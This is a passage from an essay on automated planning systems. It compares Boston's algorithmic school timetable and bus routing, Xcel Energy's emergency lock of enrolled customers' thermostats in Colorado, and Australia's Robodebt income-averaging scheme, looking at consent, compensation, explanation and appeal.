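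For pupils who stayed in the district, one could defend this as taking turns within a single childhood, since a child who got up early at age six could sleep later at sixteen. That defence doesn't cover families who left after primary school, who would only have lost, or students already in high school, who would only have gained. It was also unclear how early starts affect young children. CBS News' *Boston Parents Voice Concerns Over New School Start Times* quotes John Hanlon, the district's head of operations, as claiming research favours 7:15 over 9:30 for primary pupils. According to WGBH, Chang and members of the committee acknowledged there was little research on such early starts.

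The biggest losses would have fallen on a minority of schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. The Mendell, a primary school, would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and ended at 1:55 instead of 4:10. The school day would have stayed the same length, so a planner that counted only families' free hours would have recorded no loss. But those free hours would have moved from the morning to the early afternoon, when most parents are at work.

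How much this mattered depended on the family. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) cites a parent's estimate that after-school care for two children at one centre cost more than 700 dollars a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. For Jane Miller's family, the main concern was time together. In the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*, she said that her children's father worked nights and spent time with them in the mornings, which was one reason the family had chosen a school with a late start.

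The Henderson, a school that teaches disabled and other children together, would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Lucy Karp, a three-year-old pupil there, was fed slowly overnight through a tube and needed almost two hours to get ready. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils. Her father, who wrote the column in *BPS Parent*, was at home during the day and admitted that his family would cope better than some. Another Henderson parent, with three children there, was delighted that they would be home earlier. The program gave the whole school one start time, and no single penalty for the school could reflect how the change affected both families.

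The district planned to spend the savings in classrooms, but the money could have compensated many of the families who lost most. One primary school charged 325 dollars per child per month for after-school care. Over a ten-month school year, 12 million dollars would have paid for about 3,700 places, enough for roughly half the pupils at 17 schools of average size. The plan may therefore have come close to passing the Kaldor–Hicks test for these families' childcare bills, though not for Miller's lost mornings.

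### The protests and the designers' defence

More than 80 people signed up to speak at the committee's next meeting, and an online petition gathered over 8,000 signatures. Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, argued that no school's time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. Like the caps in the traffic models, this would have limited individual loss. It would have stopped many of the changes, since the median was already an hour. The Mendell could still have reached 7:15 in three years, which would have given its parents time to adapt but made them rearrange their routines three times.

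Chang withdrew the new times on 22 December, about nine months before they would have taken effect. The case therefore shows how people reacted to losses they expected, but not whether most families would have adjusted, as some Henderson parents predicted they would.

The designers thought the protest had defended an unfair advantage. They put their case to Joi Ito, then at MIT's Media Lab, who had signed an article criticising the plan before he knew them. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all white, although white families made up about 15 per cent of the district. He came to believe that the plan was better for most people and that residents would have agreed if they had understood its aims.

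Part of this defence is persuasive. Families with good hours since 1990 compared the plan with their existing timetable, while the designers compared it with a fair share. By the designers' standard, some of the protesters were losing something they had no special claim to. Families with bad hours also had less say. Bertsimas and his students found that schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates to the district's survey, so both the survey and the protest probably gave too much weight to people who were already doing well.

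Privileged families were joined in their criticism by the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. *Read the letter from the NAACP condemning the new Boston Public School* (2017) reports that the branch and two other groups signed a letter calling the changes to primary schools shameful. They pointed out that parents of colour more often have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so an early finish would hurt them more. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother, told the committee that she already couldn't afford after-school programmes for her five children. Spreading early starts equally would still hurt some families more than others if some parents could leave work at two o'clock and others would be sacked for it.

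Critics also objected to how the district had treated them. In a statement in the Bay State Banner, a local newspaper, parents and students asked the district to begin with respect for families and complained of a "soul-less algorithm". Officials had held 17 meetings, but according to the statement they never asked parents whether they would accept earlier starts for primary schools. One father at the Mendell said parents there remembered only general questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start, to which a parent whose child starts at 9:30 might well say yes with 8:30 in mind.

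The district had therefore asked people for their preferences without telling them the trade-off it faced. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) notes that few parents had understood that later start times for high schools would mean earlier ones for primary schools. The Globe later published an interactive version of the model that let readers see how costs, preferences and students' health affected one another. Ito thought this version would have been extremely useful at the start.

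### Excluding people or moving them too far

The sources disagree about why the Boston plan failed. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* attributes the failure to the size of the changes. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a study of language-model agents that help people use optimisation programs, attributes it to people feeling excluded and contrasts Boston with San Francisco.

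Delarue and Martin also took part in the San Francisco project, where they changed their approach. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, which they wrote with Zhen Lian, describes how they settled for rougher estimates of bus costs so that the program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of half an hour. Officials could add a requirement by ticking boxes in a spreadsheet and see what became possible. All 133 of the city's schools changed their schedules in 2021, and the district saved more than 5 million dollars a year. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, reports that a majority of primary school parents and staff appeared to approve in a survey a year later.

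San Francisco is an encouraging example, but its method wasn't the only difference from Boston. A new state law required later starts for older students, so the district couldn't keep its old timetable for long. It also chose the new times while pupils were studying online from home during the pandemic. Few families had a working morning routine to lose, whereas Boston's plan would have disrupted thousands. Both explanations of Boston's failure are consistent with what happened in San Francisco.

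The same team also produced bus routes for Boston in the same year, and the district did adopt those. The program first assigns pupils to stops and joins the stops into several possible sets of trips for each school. It then chooses the combination that lets buses move most efficiently from one school to the next, because the best routes for one school may leave its buses in the wrong place for another.

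Bertsimas and his students found that 530 buses could do the work of 650. To ease the change, the district removed only 50 in the first year, which cut the fleet by 7 per cent and saved about 5 million dollars. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* reports that no pupil's planned ride exceeds an hour and that staff still adjust routes by hand during the year.

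These routes were probably easier to accept partly because the district gave up more than half of the possible reduction at first, capped the longest rides and kept people who could correct a bad route. The average doesn't show how many children got a longer ride, but a few extra minutes on a bus are much easier to cope with than a school day that begins two hours earlier. The new routes mostly removed waste, while setting the timetable also meant deciding which children should have the best hours.

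### Colorado's thermostats

In Colorado, people had agreed to the system in advance and received money for it. On 30 August 2022, hot weather and the unexpected loss of a power plant left the utility Xcel Energy short of electricity, so it took control of about 22,000 customers' thermostats to reduce demand for air conditioning. Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022) and Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* both attribute that figure to the company.

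The lock lasted for hours. One customer found his thermostat fixed at 78 or 79 degrees Fahrenheit (about 26 Celsius), and some people reported that their homes reached 88 degrees (31 Celsius). The aim was to stop demand from overwhelming the grid (Calma, 2022). Xcel had about 1.3 million customers in the state, so fewer than 2 per cent of them bore a loss that helped keep the power on for the rest. If the alternative was a serious risk of a blackout, the 22,000 locked-out customers may have gained too, since a blackout would have turned off their air conditioning.

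The affected customers had all joined a voluntary programme called AC Rewards. According to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022), it paid 100 dollars at enrolment and 25 dollars a year. Customers could normally override the company's settings, but not in an emergency. This was the first such emergency in the programme's six years, so a customer who had joined at the start had received about 250 dollars and been unable to override the settings once.

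Not everyone who had agreed to the terms remembered or understood them. KNSI (2022), a Minnesota radio station, reported that some Colorado customers felt dumb for signing up. In a follow-up, Denver7 described a woman in Greeley whose home reached 80 degrees. She thought her air conditioner had broken and paid 99 dollars for a service call, nearly four times the annual payment. A text message could have saved her that money without using more electricity.

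Everyone also receives the same payment, even though the heat harms some people more than others. A few hours at 88 degrees is unpleasant for a healthy adult but can endanger a frail person or a baby. Joining is voluntary, which limits this problem because the people who suffer most in the heat have the strongest reason to stay out. Asking for volunteers for a night shift has the same advantage. Voluntary enrolment works only if people know when they join that an emergency lock is possible and how hot their home might become.

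Leaving the program doesn't appear to be expensive. Under the customer agreement that Xcel Energy filed in South Dakota, the company can stop paying the annual reward to a customer who withdraws in the first year or tampers with the thermostat. But a right to leave is of little use to someone who discovers halfway through a heatwave that the thermostat won't respond.

The programme continued despite the complaints. Denver7 reported the week after the lock that Xcel might use such controls more often. An enrolment page run by EnergyHub, a company that works with utilities, still offers Colorado customers the same payments as in 2022, 100 dollars and then 25 dollars a year, even though they now have better reason to expect a lock. The page lists similar payments in four other states.

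### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler arithmetic than the other two systems and did far more damage. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare. In July 2023 the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

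A person's benefit depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a figure for the year. When the tax and benefit records seemed to disagree and the person did not explain why, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

Suppose a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. A student earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then has no work and correctly claims the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. The system averages her wages over the whole year, which gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been only 50 dollars, so the system calculates a debt of 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars, although she owes nothing.

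The method gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage but can go badly wrong for people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The system's errors were therefore concentrated among the people it dealt with most, and checking more cases could not make them cancel out.

Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves. Under Robodebt, people had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with years-old payslips from employers that had closed. The letters did not clearly explain the averaging, so many recipients could not see what was wrong with the figure.

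In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and said the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from some 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about 4,070 dollars and the average payment about 1,970. Each of these sums is tiny in a national budget, and a well-paid official could have recovered from one within months, but people on benefits often had no savings to pay it from.

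Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, learned of her supposed debt of about 2,750 dollars when the government took her tax refund. Others suffered much more. The Royal Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and it was confident that there had been other such tragedies. No one could have told these men apart from people who were merely annoyed by the letter by looking only at how many dollars each owed.

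Appeals corrected individual debts but did not change the system. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in court, where it might have lost publicly, and kept sending the same letters to other people. Lawyers in one of its departments had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. The government did not concede in court that such a debt was invalid until November 2019, in Amato's case.

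Compensation came late. In the settlement that Murphy approved, the government added 112 million dollars to its refunds and cancelled debts, or less than 300 dollars for each of the 433,000 people. After the Royal Commission revealed more about what officials knew, the victims' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars, subject to the court's approval. Holmes had not recommended a separate scheme to assess each person's loss, because she thought it would be too complicated and the money would be better spent on raising welfare benefits. Her reasoning resembles Hicks's point that planners should count the cost of compensating people, although higher benefits would not necessarily reach the people Robodebt had hurt.

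Robodebt is much better evidence about measurement than about benevolence. Its purpose was to save money, and officials kept it going after they had reason to know it was unlawful. But even a government that cared deeply about these people would have sent the same letters if it trusted the same formula, at least until somebody complained and it listened.

### Comparing the three

| | Boston's timetable | Colorado's thermostats | Robodebt |
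|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Public meetings and a survey, but no agreement from those who would lose | Individual enrolment, though some people missed the emergency terms | None |
| Compensation | No direct payment | The same payment for everyone, in advance | Refunds and settlements, years later |
| Explanation | General aims before the vote, actual hours after it | A message on the thermostat | Letters that did not make the averaging clear |
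| Appeal | No new calculation for a single school | No override during the emergency | Rulings that helped one person at a time |
| What the system missed | Families' jobs, care and routines | Health, and how hot each home became | When people had earned their wages, and what repayment would do to them |

One tolerable result out of three doesn't show how often such systems succeed or fail, since all three cases became well known because people objected to them. A program that shortens bus routes without complaint rarely makes the national news. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Colorado's customers had consented and been paid, but they also lost only a few hours of comfort, so it is impossible to tell which of these kept the damage small.

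These cases show that some safeguards can exist on paper and fail in practice. Boston consulted thousands of people without asking about the change that would hurt them most. The woman in Greeley had consented to the thermostat lock but didn't recognise it when it happened. Australians could appeal their welfare debts, and some won, but the government repeated the same error against others. Consent and compensation are moral demands about what a planner owes each person, but whether a planner has met them depends on details such as the wording of a survey question.

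The cases also suggest that a planner should not use the same measure to impose a loss and to check whether it was small. Boston's program judged requests for a different time using the same penalties that had produced the timetable, and Robodebt treated average income as proof of a debt when the recipient had not explained it. In both cases, the missing information had to come from the people affected. Boston's officials received it within two weeks because parents learned their new hours at the same time and could organise. Robodebt's victims received separate letters, and many assumed they had made the mistake themselves.

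Two proposals would make it easier to challenge such decisions. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian government explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and publish the underlying rules so independent experts could examine them. Goodman suggests that a program like Boston's could also show how changing the result for one neighbourhood would affect everyone else. Lucy Karp's father could then have asked what it would take to keep the Henderson at 8:30, and the district would have had to say how many extra buses that required.
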